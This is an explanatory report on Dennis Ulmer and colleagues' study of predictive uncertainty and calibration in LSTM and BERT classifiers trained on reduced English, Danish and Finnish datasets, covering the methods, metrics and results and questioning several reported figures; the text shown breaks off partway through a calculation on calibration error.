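# Dennis Ulmer's study of uncertainty and calibration methods in NLP when training data is scarce

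## What did the study ask, and what data did it use?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust an individual prediction. A neural text classifier assigns a probability to each label and predicts the most probable one. Its predictive uncertainty is a number that expresses how doubtful that prediction is, and confidence is the opposite. The number is useful where errors have serious consequences, such as in sorting medical notes or legal files, because a person can check the doubtful cases and leave the rest.

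By 2022 researchers had tested uncertainty estimates widely on images and tabular data, but much less in natural language processing (NLP). Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, compared eight classifiers on English, Danish and Finnish text and trained them on several amounts of data. Five of the eight use LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text token by token, and were trained from scratch. The other three build on BERT, a transformer network pre-trained on large text collections and then fine-tuned on the task. Dennis Ulmer was a doctoral student at the IT University of Copenhagen, supervised by Christian Hardmeier and Jes Frellsen. The paper appeared in December 2022 in the Findings of EMNLP, an NLP conference, and became section 4.2 of Ulmer's doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024).

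### What uncertainty and calibration mean

Ulmer and colleagues use an example from astronomy to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli described *canali* on Mars, an Italian word that can mean artificial canals or natural channels. English translators chose "canals", and the idea of irrigation on Mars entered popular culture. Without further context, both translations are valid, and more training text would not make either one the right answer. This is data uncertainty (also "aleatoric"), which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. If a translation system's training text only ever paired the word with "canals", the system would have too little evidence to determine its parameters for the other sense. This is model uncertainty ("epistemic"), and examples of the missing sense would reduce it.

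The distinction between model uncertainty and data uncertainty matters in a study of scarce data. Only model uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows and be high on text unlike anything in that set.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence each, about 900 of them should be right. Good calibration alone does not make an uncertainty estimate useful. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which predictions are wrong. The study therefore measures calibration separately from how well uncertainty estimates identify errors and unfamiliar text.

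Ulmer and colleagues posed three research questions:

- Which approaches give the best uncertainty estimates and the best calibration?
- How does the amount of training data affect the models?
- How do the approaches differ in the way they estimate uncertainty?

The study differs from similar work in its question about training data. The nearest comparable work, a text-classification benchmark that Van Landeghem and colleagues published the same year, did not examine the effect of data quantity or language.

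### Three languages, three tasks

Each language comes with its own task and its own dataset.

| | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Clinc Plus | Dan+ (news) | Finnish UD Treebank |
| Task | Intent classification | Named entity recognition | Part-of-speech tagging |
| What gets a label | The whole query | Each token | Each token |
| Full training set (sequences) | 15,000 | 4,382 | 12,217 |
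| Training sizes in the study | 15,000 / 12,500 / 10,000 | 4,000 / 2,000 / 1,000 | 10,000 / 7,500 / 5,000 |
| OOD test set | 1,000 out-of-scope commands | 109 tweets | 2,122 sentences of mixed origin |

The English data are short requests to a digital assistant. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write them for *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. The classifier has to identify the intent of each request, such as a transfer for "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking". There are 150 intents, with 100 training queries each.

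In the Danish task, the model marks which tokens belong to the name of a person, place, organisation or the like. Plank, Jensen and van der Goot (2021) annotated the news sentences in *DAN+*. Only 45% of the training sentences contain a name, so most tokens are labelled "no name", and a model can reach high accuracy while finding few names. In the Finnish task, the model labels the part of speech of every word. The training text comes from ten sources, including Wikipedia, online fiction, European legislation and student magazines. Kanerva and Ginter (2022) list all ten in *Out-of-Domain Evaluation of Finnish Dependency Parsing*.

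The largest Danish training set is four times the size of the smallest, compared with twice for Finnish and one and a half times for English. The Danish data are therefore the most likely to show any effect of training-set size. Even the smallest English set has about 67 queries per intent, more than the 50 per intent in the reduced version that Larson and colleagues made to imitate limited data.

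### How the smaller training sets came about

A careless draw from a corpus can distort it, for instance by losing rare labels or favouring short sentences. Ulmer and colleagues therefore drew their samples in stages. For English, where each query carries one label, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Sort all queries into buckets by label, and within each bucket into smaller buckets by length.
2. Draw a label, with the probability it has in the full corpus.
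3. Draw a length, in proportion to how common it is among queries with that label.
4. Draw one query at random from the bucket that matches both.

Danish and Finnish sentences carry one label per token, so no single label can define a bucket. Here the procedure groups sentences by length first. Within a length group, a sentence's chance of selection depends on how well its labels align with those of the whole corpus. The measure of alignment is a cross-entropy, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the group. The paper's description leaves open which distribution supplies the weights, and this makes a difference. One reading gives each sentence *s* the score

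a(s) = Σₖ qₛ(k) · log p(k),

where qₛ(k) is the share of label *k* in the sentence and p(k) its share in the corpus. This score is highest for a sentence made up entirely of the commonest label, and not for one that mirrors the corpus. In Danish it would favour sentences without any names.

Ulmer and colleagues checked their sub-samples of 100 and 1,000 sequences by comparing the frequencies of the most common words, the sentence lengths and the labels with those in the full training sets. The word frequencies differed visibly from the original at 100 sequences but came close to it at 1,000.

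They also used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The language model here is a simple one, a trigram model that predicts each token from the two before it. Over a text of *N* tokens its perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Ulmer and colleagues trained one model per language on the full training set and used it to score the other texts. In-distribution (ID) text comes from the same source as the training text; out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from a different source or is of a different kind.

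| Perplexity | Full training set | Sub-samples of 1,000 | ID test set | OOD test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 | 120.3 |
| Danish | 112.7 | 249.3 | 418.7 | 524.3 |
| Finnish | 116.5 | 260.4 | 1,374.8 | 1,284.8 |

Ulmer and colleagues accept the sub-samples as representative because their perplexity stays below that of the ID test set. This standard is lenient because the trigram model's training text already contained every sentence in the sub-samples. A faithful sample should therefore score close to the full training set, but the Danish and Finnish samples score more than twice as high. The gap doesn't close as the samples grow. Danish perplexity is 252.5 for 100 sentences, 247.1 for 500 and 249.3 for 1,000. The difference looks more systematic than random, and could lie either in the sentences that the procedure tends to select or in how the scores were computed.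 If it lies in the sentences, the composition of the training sets may change with their size, since a sample of 4,000 distinct sentences out of 4,382 can differ little from the original, while a sample of 1,000 can differ more. Ulmer and colleagues call scoring with a trigram model rather crude.

### How different is the out-of-distribution text?

The OOD test sets are meant to show whether a model becomes less sure when the input is unfamiliar, so they need to differ from the training data. Ulmer and colleagues compared word frequencies, sentence lengths and, where possible, labels with those of the training sets, this time looking for differences. They also ran the perplexity check, and the results varied considerably by language. OOD perplexity is 2.3 times the ID test figure in English, 1.25 times in Danish and slightly lower than the ID figure in Finnish.

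The English OOD set holds requests that match none of the 150 intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Larson and colleagues collected them partly from crowd workers' failed attempts to write requests for the regular intents and partly with prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. The method was otherwise the same as for the regular requests, so the two kinds are similar in style and length. None of the labels the classifiers learned is correct for these requests, so accuracy and calibration cannot be computed on this set.

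The Danish tweets differ from the news sentences in length and content as well as source. Plank and colleagues searched for tweets with Danish emotion words, to avoid collecting mostly news, and kept those with at least three words missing from a spelling dictionary. By their token counts, the test tweets average about 46 tokens, against 18 for the news sentences, and 77% of the tweets contain a name, against 48% of the news sentences. A model could therefore respond to length or the density of names as much as to the language of Twitter. The set has only 109 tweets, so any result on it rests on few texts. Plank and colleagues also offer two other social media test sets, which the study did not use. One of them, from the defunct Danish platform Arto, is much further from standard spelling, with 15.2% of its tokens needing correction, compared with 2.3% in the tweets.

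The Finnish OOD text is no more surprising than ordinary Finnish test text, as measured by perplexity. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that Finnish grammar is the reason. Finnish builds words by stacking endings, so even familiar kinds of text contain many forms that the training set lacks. The make-up of the OOD set probably contributes too. Ulmer and colleagues describe it as hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry, but 584 of its 2,122 sentences come from general web documents, which supply over a third of its words. According to Kanerva and Ginter, who built the set, these documents are among the parts closest to the training text. Another 939 sentences, 44% of the total, come from just two patients' nursing records.

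A more direct test nevertheless suggests that the Finnish shift is real. Kanerva and Ginter trained a parser on the same Finnish training data, and its part-of-speech accuracy fell from 97.9% on the ID test set to 92.5% on the OOD set. Perhaps two points of the drop come from errors in splitting the text into words, which would not affect a tagger given text that is already split. Accuracy also varied widely within the OOD set, with 96.3% on web documents, 89.2% on nursing records and 83.5% on tweets. The set therefore mixes nearly familiar text with very unfamiliar text, and an average over it hides the difference.

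The out-of-distribution test is not quite the same for the BERT models as for the LSTMs trained from scratch. The Finnish BERT's pre-training text was 52% discussion forums and 33% web pages, and the Danish BERT's included debate forums and web text. Some of the out-of-distribution material is therefore new to the BERT models only relative to their fine-tuning data, but entirely new to the LSTMs.

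### What "low-resource" means here

Ulmer and colleagues describe their subject as low-resource languages, a term that has no agreed definition, according to the survey *NaijaNLP* (2025). Another survey, *The Zeno's Paradox of ‘Low-Resource’ Languages* (2024), found that definitions draw on four aspects: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, existing artifacts such as data and linguistic knowledge, and how much say speakers have in the technology. Ulmer and colleagues count Danish and Finnish as low-resource languages and use English to simulate one. Their experiments vary only the number of labelled training sequences. One cutoff they cite, from work on dependency parsing, is fewer than 5,000 annotated sentences. The Danish training sets are all smaller than that, the smallest Finnish set has exactly 5,000, and the English sets have two to three times as many. Unlabelled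 text is not scarce in any of the three languages, and the Finnish BERT alone was trained on 3.3 billion tokens of it.

A cut-down corpus also differs from one that was always small. In *High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations*, ter Hoeve, Grangier and Schluter (2022) used treebanks for 100 languages and reduced six large corpora to the size of smaller ones. The reduced corpus had the richer vocabulary in the vast majority of cases. They then trained English part-of-speech taggers on sets of 1,000 sentences each and found higher scores where the vocabulary was larger, although those sets also contained more tokens. They sampled purely at random, whereas Ulmer and colleagues matched lengths and labels, but this matching does not remove the extra vocabulary. The simulated scarcity is therefore probably milder than real scarcity, and the difference is probably smallest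 for Danish, where the full corpus is itself small.

Since each language has its own task, a difference between the Danish and Finnish results could come from the language, the task, the amount of data or the choice of OOD text. Ulmer acknowledges in an appendix to the thesis that the effect of dataset size cannot be separated from that of the task. The range of languages is also narrow, since all three are European and use the Latin script, and English and Danish are both Germanic. Ulmer and colleagues call this a "glaring shortcoming" and attribute it to limited resources and a lack of suitable OOD test sets. The tasks are limited to labelling whole sequences or single tokens and do not include text generation.

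## How do the compared methods express uncertainty, and how are they scored?

Whether it labels a whole query or a single token, each of the eight classifiers ends with the same step. It computes one raw score per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A single predicted distribution expresses some doubt, since (.5, .5) is less certain than (.9, .1). But it doesn't show whether the doubt comes from ambiguous text or from poorly determined parameters. Six of the eight models therefore make ten predictions per input, and the disagreement among them provides a second measure of uncertainty. The other two, the plain LSTM and DDU BERT, make only one.

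### Five LSTMs trained from scratch

The plain LSTM is the baseline. It carries a memory from token to token, and learned gates control what enters, stays and leaves. During training, dropout sets a random part of the activations to zero, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. At prediction time dropout is off, so the same text always gets the same probabilities.

The Variational LSTM keeps dropout on when it makes predictions. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, which Siddhant and Lipton (2018) describe in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*. The trained network runs several times, with different values randomly set to zero each time, and the outputs are compared. Dropout had worked badly on recurrent connections until Gal and Ghahramani (2015) adapted it in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*.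 Their version draws one pattern of zeros per sequence and keeps it for every token, as the *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains. A new pattern at each token would repeatedly damage the network's memory. With a fixed pattern, each run reads the whole sentence with the same thinned-out network. In theory, each thinned network is a sample from an approximation of the posterior, which is the distribution of parameter values that remain plausible given the training data.

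The Bayesian LSTM learns such a distribution directly. Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, took a method called Bayes by Backprop from simpler networks and applied it to recurrent ones. Each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value, and the network draws its actual weights as θ = μ + σ·ε, where ε is standard normal noise. Training minimises

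L = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ) − log p(y | θ, x) ],

where q is the learned distribution over weights and p(θ) is the prior, the distribution assumed before training. The first two terms keep q close to the prior, and the last favours weights that give the correct labels high probability. In training, the network draws weights once per minibatch and holds them fixed along each sequence, according to the review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025). At prediction time, ten draws give ten predictions.

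Ulmer and colleagues list a Finnish setting for this model that looks wrong. They searched values between −8 and −2 for ρ, which determines the initial σ, but list 0.11 for Finnish. Under the usual conversion, σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), each Finnish weight would start with a standard deviation of about 0.75, compared with 0.001 in English. Either the list contains a mistake or noise overwhelmed the Finnish model from the start.

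*Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2020) describes the ST-τ LSTM, which moves randomly among a small set of learned states, or centroids, as it processes a sentence. After each token, the network compares its memory with the centroids, turns the similarities into probabilities and samples the next state from them. A temperature, τ, controls how random this step is. Repeated runs over the same sentence can therefore take different paths and produce different predictions. Wang and colleagues present the design as a way to avoid the heavy tuning and doubled parameter count of rival methods. The Danish model has 5 centroids and the Finnish one has 30.

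The LSTM ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained plain LSTMs. Its members use the same settings as the plain LSTM, so comparing the two isolates the effect of averaging. Networks trained from different random starts often converge to quite different solutions, while Monte Carlo dropout only produces variants of one solution. Ulmer cites this as a reason to expect better uncertainty estimates from ensembles. The drawback is that the ensemble requires ten training runs.

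### Three versions of BERT

Variational BERT applies Monte Carlo dropout to a fine-tuned transformer. Xiao, Gomez and Gal proposed this for machine translation in 2020 but did not specify exactly how to use the dropout. Ulmer and colleagues switched on BERT's existing dropout layers and ran ten passes.

SNGP BERT (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) is designed to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. It replaces BERT's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples. Each logit then has a variance as well as a mean, and the variance grows with distance from those examples. This only helps if the layers below map familiar and unfamiliar text to different regions. When they map both to the same region, the failure is called feature collapse. Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent this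 by limiting how much each layer can distort distances.

Ulmer and colleagues changed SNGP in two ways. They updated the covariance matrix behind the variances throughout training, not just in the last epoch. They also sampled predictions instead of using the original's closed-form approximation, because they needed samples to measure disagreement. A poor result for SNGP BERT may therefore be due to these changes and not the original method.

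DDU BERT (deep deterministic uncertainty) makes a single prediction and separately checks how familiar the input is. After fine-tuning, the method fits one Gaussian per label to the network's last-layer features on the training set. For a new input with features *h*, it then computes the log-probability

log p(h) = log Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ),

where πₖ is the share of label *k* in the training data, and μₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance of its features. A low value means that the features resemble those of no known label. The other seven models have no equivalent, because they learn only to separate labels and not how likely an input is.

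### From predictions to uncertainty scores

The study compares several formulas, called uncertainty metrics, for turning the predictions into a single number per token or query. In the table, H is entropy, *b* indexes the ten predictions and a bar marks their average.

| Metric | Formula | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | maxₖ pₖ | confidence |
| Softmax gap | largest pₖ − second-largest pₖ | confidence |
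| Predictive entropy | H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | uncertainty |
| Dempster-Shafer | K / (K + Σₖ exp(zₖ)) | uncertainty |
| Class variance | (1/K) Σₖ mean over *b* of (pₖ⁽ᵇ⁾ − p̄ₖ)² | uncertainty |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − mean over *b* of H(p⁽ᵇ⁾) | uncertainty |
| Feature log-probability (DDU BERT only) | log p(h) | familiar input |

The first four need only one prediction, and models with ten use the average. Class variance and mutual information need several.

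The Dempster-Shafer metric uses logits because softmax discards their overall level. With two labels, the logits (0, 0) and (3, 3) both give the probabilities (.5, .5), but the metric is .50 for the first pair and .05 for the second. Probabilities can also saturate far from the training data, so logits might be more informative about unfamiliar text. But the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities and doesn't change when all logits rise by the same amount, so there is little reason to expect training to make their level meaningful.

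Mutual information is the metric meant to separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one predicts (.9, .1) and the other (.1, .9). Their average is (.5, .5), and its entropy of .693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is the total uncertainty. Each member alone has an entropy of only .325, which counts as data uncertainty. The difference, .368, is the mutual information and counts as model uncertainty, because the members are fairly confident but disagree. If both members predict (.5, .5), the total is again .693, but the mutual information is zero. Maximum probability, softmax gap and predictive entropy are the same in both cases, while class variance is .16 in the first and 0 in the second. In theory, mutual information should be especially high on out-of-distribution text, but this doesn't establish how well it isolates model uncertainty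 in practice.

The paper says that higher values mean more confidence for every metric, but in four of the formulas it prints, higher values mean less confidence. Some signs must therefore change before scoring, and a mistake there would make a good result look bad. The main results table also shows only the best value across metrics for each model and measure. Choosing the best metric on the test data makes every model look better, and probably favours the models with ten predictions, because their best value is picked from six metrics and the plain LSTM's from four.

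For Danish and Finnish, the uncertainty of a sentence is the mean over its tokens. Averaging can hide a single highly uncertain token. A 20-token sentence with one token at 1.0 and the rest at .05 scores .098, slightly less than a sentence in which every token scores .1. Ulmer and colleagues also tried the maximum over tokens and report similar results. The sequence length, 35 tokens for the LSTMs and 128 for the BERT models, may also distort the scores. The Danish tweets average about 46 tokens, so many exceed the LSTM limit, and the paper doesn't explain how the extra tokens are handled.

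### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of predictions. It sorts the predictions by confidence into bins of equal width, ten in this study, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ of the N predictions fall into bin *m*. Take 100 predictions. In one bin are 60 with a mean confidence of .95, of which 90% are right. In another are 40 with a mean confidence of .65, of which 75% are right. The ECE is .6 × .05 + .4 × .10 = .07. It can't exceed 1, a limit that many of the values printed in the paper break. ECE considers only the most probable label, and it depends on the bins, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

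Adaptive calibration error (ACE) addresses both points. It covers the probabilities of all labels, and it sets the boundaries so that each of R ranges (again ten) holds the same number of predictions:

ACE = (1/(K·R)) Σₖ Σᵣ |accuracy(r, k) − mean confidence(r, k)|.

ACE covers the probabilities of all labels, and with 150 intents, most of these are close to zero, as are their errors. ACE therefore tends to be smaller for tasks with many labels, unless the calculation leaves out the tiny probabilities. This makes comparing ACE between models safer than comparing it between datasets.

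The training procedure also affects calibration. For Danish and Finnish, Ulmer and colleagues weighted the loss by the inverse of each label's frequency, so that rare labels would count more. For rare labels, the probabilities that minimise this loss are higher than the true ones, so the training itself makes all the Danish and Finnish models somewhat miscalibrated.

Coverage and width measure calibration through prediction sets. Each set contains the most probable labels, added in order until their probabilities total at least 95%. For example, probabilities of .70, .20, .07 and .03 give a set of three labels. Coverage is how often the set includes the right label, and width is the average number of labels in it. The two need to be read together, since a set of all labels always has perfect coverage. The study treats higher coverage as better, but for a 95% set, coverage of 100% suggests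 that the model spreads its probability too widely.

### Measuring whether uncertainty is informative

To test whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar text, the study pools the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets and measures how well the uncertainty score separates them. It uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD item has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ID item. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

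AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all levels of recall. Items are ranked from most to least uncertain. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of OOD items among those passed so far, and recall is the share of all OOD items already found. A random order gives a precision equal to the share of OOD items in the pool, so chance level differs by dataset. For example, a Danish model with an AUROC of .50 has an AUPR of .14, while Finnish models with an AUROC of .51 reach about .6. An AUPR of .5 would thus be well above chance in Danish and below it in Finnish. Readers cannot calculate the exact chance levels from the paper's dataset table, because it lists the OOD test sets beside the training sets rather than the ID test sets.

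Ulmer and colleagues use this separation only as a test and do not recommend uncertainty as a practical detector of OOD text. Because a model can also be right about unfamiliar text, they measure whether uncertainty is higher where the loss is higher, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking by uncertainty matches the ranking by loss. It is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose four tokens have losses of .1, .4, .9 and 2.0 and uncertainties of .2, .1, .6 and .8. In five of the six pairs, the token with the higher loss also has the higher uncertainty. The first two tokens are the exception, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = .67. Token τ is computed over individual tokens, and sequence τ over whole sentences or queries.

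Token τ depends on accuracy. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. When the prediction is right, that probability is also the maximum probability, so the two measures rank all correctly labelled tokens identically. The plain LSTM labels 93% of Danish tokens correctly, so about 86.5% of token pairs contain two correct tokens, and the measures agree on the order of those pairs. Even if they disagreed on every other pair, τ would be about .73, but the LSTM's best token τ is only .50. The study must therefore have computed the loss or the ranking in some other way, and the label weights from training may be part of the explanation.

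### Comparing models across training runs

Neural networks give somewhat different results each time they are trained, so the study reports means and standard deviations over five random seeds. To decide whether one model beats another, it uses the almost stochastic order (ASO) test, as implemented in *deep-significance* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022).

The test compares whole distributions of scores, not just their means. Line up each model's scores from worst to best. If model A is at least as good as model B at every rank, A is stochastically dominant. This is a strict condition, so the test measures how badly the scores violate it:

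ε = (squared differences at ranks where A is worse) / (squared differences at all ranks).

If A scores .80, .82, .84, .86 and .88 and B scores .81, .81, .82, .83 and .84, A is worse only when their lowest scores are compared, and ε is 1/31, or about .03. An ε of 0 means A dominates completely, and .5 means neither is ahead. Because a few runs could give a low ε by luck, the test resamples the scores to estimate how much ε varies and adds a safety margin. A counts as better if the resulting upper bound, ε_min, is below a threshold.

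The study set this threshold at 0.3. Ulmer's thesis later recommends 0.2 as a better balance between false alarms and missed differences, although it still uses 0.3 when it presents the study. In the thesis's simulations with five normally distributed scores per model, the test with a 0.3 threshold wrongly rated one of two identical models as better in 9.4% of cases. When one model really was better, by a third of a standard deviation, the test missed it 79% of the time. With five seeds, a missing significance mark is therefore weak evidence that two models perform equally well. The test also covers only the variation between training runs. All five Danish runs are evaluated on the same 109 tweets, so comparing them can't show whether another set of tweets would give the same ranking.

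## Which methods came out best?

Ulmer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned BERT models and LSTM ensembles combine high accuracy with good calibration and informative uncertainty estimates, but only on in-distribution data. They consider LSTMs more reliable on out-of-distribution data. They found no uncertainty metric that was best in every setting.

The table shows the main results for the largest training sets, averaged over five runs. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for ID text and the second for OOD text. F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro F1 averages it over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last column shows token τ for Danish and Finnish, and sequence τ for English, where each query has a single label.

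| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Width (ID) | AUROC | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | | | | |
| LSTM | .79 | .62 | 144.00 | .88 | .75 |
| Bayesian LSTM | .59 | .46 | 41.99 | .86 | .66 |
| LSTM ensemble | .81 | .64 | 4.27 | .92 | .73 |
| Variational BERT | .45 | .34 | 115.11 | .80 | .57 |
| DDU BERT | .79 | .64 | 1.46 | .88 | .87 |
| **Danish** | | | | | |
| LSTM | .93 / .92 | .26 / .19 | 19.00 | .50 | .50 / .47 |
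| Variational LSTM | .90 / .90 | .08 / .09 | 6.62 | .60 | .23 / .23 |
| ST-τ LSTM | .92 / .92 | .12 / .09 | 7.10 | .54 | .50 / .48 |
| Bayesian LSTM | .93 / .93 | .07 / .07 | 1.68 | .65 | .53 / .55 |
| LSTM ensemble | .95 / .94 | .33 / .25 | 1.62 | .60 | .44 / .45 |
| SNGP BERT | .22 / .19 | .03 / .02 | 18.84 | .86 | .17 / .26 |
| Variational BERT | .94 / .89 | .29 / .17 | 2.25 | .86 | .42 / .17 |
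| DDU BERT | .92 / .89 | .25 / .17 | 3.48 | .86 | .56 / .25 |
| **Finnish** | | | | | |
| LSTM | .75 / .69 | .57 / .53 | 16.00 | .63 | .29 / .19 |
| Variational LSTM | .27 / .26 | .03 / .03 | 1.35 | .51 | .00 / .00 |
| ST-τ LSTM | .76 / .71 | .58 / .55 | 3.32 | .62 | .31 / .21 |
| Bayesian LSTM | .27 / .26 | .03 / .03 | 16.00 | .51 | .00 / .00 |
| LSTM ensemble | .81 / .75 | .62 / .57 | 3.46 | .67 | .29 / .19 |
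| SNGP BERT | .18 / .17 | .07 / .08 | 15.00 | .54 | .15 / .15 |
| Variational BERT | .87 / .81 | .74 / .70 | 4.68 | .64 | .14 / .08 |
| DDU BERT | .87 / .81 | .72 / .68 | 2.16 | .61 | .39 / .26 |

In English, the ensemble is the most accurate model and the best at separating out-of-scope requests from ordinary ones. DDU BERT is nearly as accurate, its uncertainty follows its loss more closely (.87 against .73), and its prediction sets are much smaller, averaging 1.46 labels against 4.27. But its sets contain the right intent only 82% of the time, and the ensemble's only 87%, although both should reach about 95%. All the English models separate out-of-scope requests from ordinary ones fairly well. Ulmer and colleagues attribute this to the out-of-scope requests differing in meaning, a kind of shift that earlier work found easier to detect.

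In Danish, the ensemble has the highest accuracy and macro F1 on both test sets, but the BERT models are far better at telling tweets from news, with an AUROC of .86 against .60. In Finnish, Variational BERT and DDU BERT label more words correctly than the ensemble (87% against 81%), but the ensemble has a slightly higher AUROC. No model separates the Finnish sets well, which is unsurprising because a simple language model predicted the OOD text at least as well as the ID test text.

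Averaging ten networks in an ensemble raises accuracy over the plain LSTM by two points in English and Danish and by six in Finnish, and raises AUROC by .04 to .10. It does not improve the ranking of errors. Danish token τ falls from .50 to .44 on ID text, and the Finnish figure stays at .29.

### Which uncertainty metric worked best?

For AUROC, the best metric varies by model. Across the 21 models in the table, Dempster-Shafer is best seven times, predictive entropy six times and maximum probability four times. For token τ on in-distribution text, maximum probability is best in 11 of 16 cases, even though it is the simplest metric.

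Mutual information does worse on OOD text than theory predicts. It gives the best AUROC for only one of the 15 models that can compute it, the English Variational BERT. DDU BERT gets its best result in every column from maximum probability, not from its own metric, the log-probability of the features. Its good scores may therefore have little to do with the step that distinguishes DDU from ordinary fine-tuning. The study doesn't include a plain fine-tuned BERT for comparison, so DDU's contribution remains unclear.

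### Are LSTMs more reliable on unfamiliar text?

The evidence favoring LSTMs on out-of-distribution text comes mainly from token-level τ on the Danish data, which measures how well a model's uncertainty indicates which tokens it labels badly. When the test text changes from news to tweets, τ falls from .56 to .25 for DDU BERT and from .42 to .17 for Variational BERT. It stays at about .45 for the LSTM ensemble and falls only from .50 to .47 for the plain LSTM.

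The Finnish results differ. DDU BERT has the highest token τ on OOD text, .26, and the best LSTM reaches .21. All the Finnish models that learned the task lose accuracy and τ on OOD text, and τ falls by about a third for DDU BERT, the plain LSTM, the ST-τ LSTM and the ensemble. Variational BERT does worse than these LSTMs, at .08, but its τ was already low on ID text. Whether BERT has an advantage over the LSTMs therefore depends on the BERT model.

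The general claim that LSTMs are more reliable on OOD data rests on 109 Danish tweets, because the English OOD requests have no correct label and hence no loss. Even on those tweets, the claim doesn't hold for every LSTM, since the Variational LSTM scores .23, slightly below DDU BERT.

The best method also depends on what "reliable" means. By AUROC, the BERT models are the better choice in Danish, because their uncertainty rises more clearly on tweets. But a model's uncertainty can rise on tweets in general and still give little indication of which words it has mislabelled. On this evidence, the BERT models are better for selecting unfamiliar texts to send to a human reader, while the ensemble is better for finding words within a tweet that may be mislabelled.

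### How failed models can score well

Several models did not learn their task, and some of them have excellent uncertainty scores. The Danish SNGP BERT labels only 22% of tokens correctly on average and its prediction sets contain nearly every label, yet its AUROC of .86 equals that of the other two BERT models. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of .35 across the five runs. One run near .92 and four near .05 would produce that mean and deviation, so the model probably learned the task in only one run.

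Three BERT models with very different accuracy all have a Danish AUROC of .86, which casts some doubt on what a high score measures. Separating tweets from news evidently doesn't require the ability to recognize names. The length of the tweets may be enough, since the BERT models can process more of a long text than the LSTMs. Pre-training could also help, since a model learns about vocabulary and style from it before being trained on any labels.

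The Danish Bayesian LSTM has the best OOD token τ in the study, .55, and an accuracy of .93, but its macro F1 is only .07. If 93% of tokens carried the label "no name", a model that labelled every token that way would score similarly, with an accuracy of .93 and a macro F1 over 19 labels of about .05. The ST-τ LSTM and the Variational LSTM are not much better at finding names, with an OOD macro F1 of .09 each. Of the four LSTMs that beat the BERT models on the tweets, only the plain LSTM and the ensemble recognise names to any meaningful extent.

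In Finnish, the Variational and Bayesian LSTMs both have an accuracy of .27 and a macro F1 of .03. A model that assigned the same label to every word would get these scores if that label covered 27% of the words and there were 16 labels. The suspicious starting value for the Finnish Bayesian LSTM's weights may explain its failure, but not the Variational LSTM's.

The Variational LSTM, the ST-τ LSTM and SNGP BERT are also missing from the English results because they did not converge. Ulmer and colleagues tried many settings for the two LSTMs, including other optimisers and learning-rate schedules, but found no clear reason for the failure. SNGP BERT's failure is more puzzling because its inventors had used the same English dataset successfully. Ulmer and colleagues point to its high variance between runs and to the two changes they made to the method.

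The English Bayesian LSTM also needed different training settings. Its validation accuracy would reach .5 and then suddenly fall back to its starting level. Ulmer and colleagues suspected that the learning rate was too high, so they lowered it earlier and cut training from the equivalent of 55 passes through the full data to 18. The model finished with an accuracy of .59. Variational BERT reached only .45 in English, with a standard deviation of .16.

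Only the plain LSTM, the ensemble and DDU BERT had competitive task scores in all three languages. The other methods' poor results are weak evidence of how good their uncertainty estimates would be after successful training.

### Calibration figures that do not add up

Ulmer and colleagues report that BERT models generally have lower calibration errors on every measure. The expected calibration error (ECE) results cannot support this, because some of the printed values are impossible. For English, ECE is between 77.02 and 77.95 for all five models. These figures are percentages, since Ulmer's thesis reprints them as .77 and .78.

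DDU BERT's other English results rule out so high an error. The following calculation is not in the paper and uses only the model's average set size, 1.46, and its accuracy, .79:

1. Every set holds at least one label, so at most 46% of the sets can hold more than one. In the remaining 54% or more, the top label alone has a probability of at least .95.
2. In a set of two labels, the top label has at least half of .95, or .475. Larger sets allow lower confidence, but they use up more of the average size and cannot raise the overall bound.
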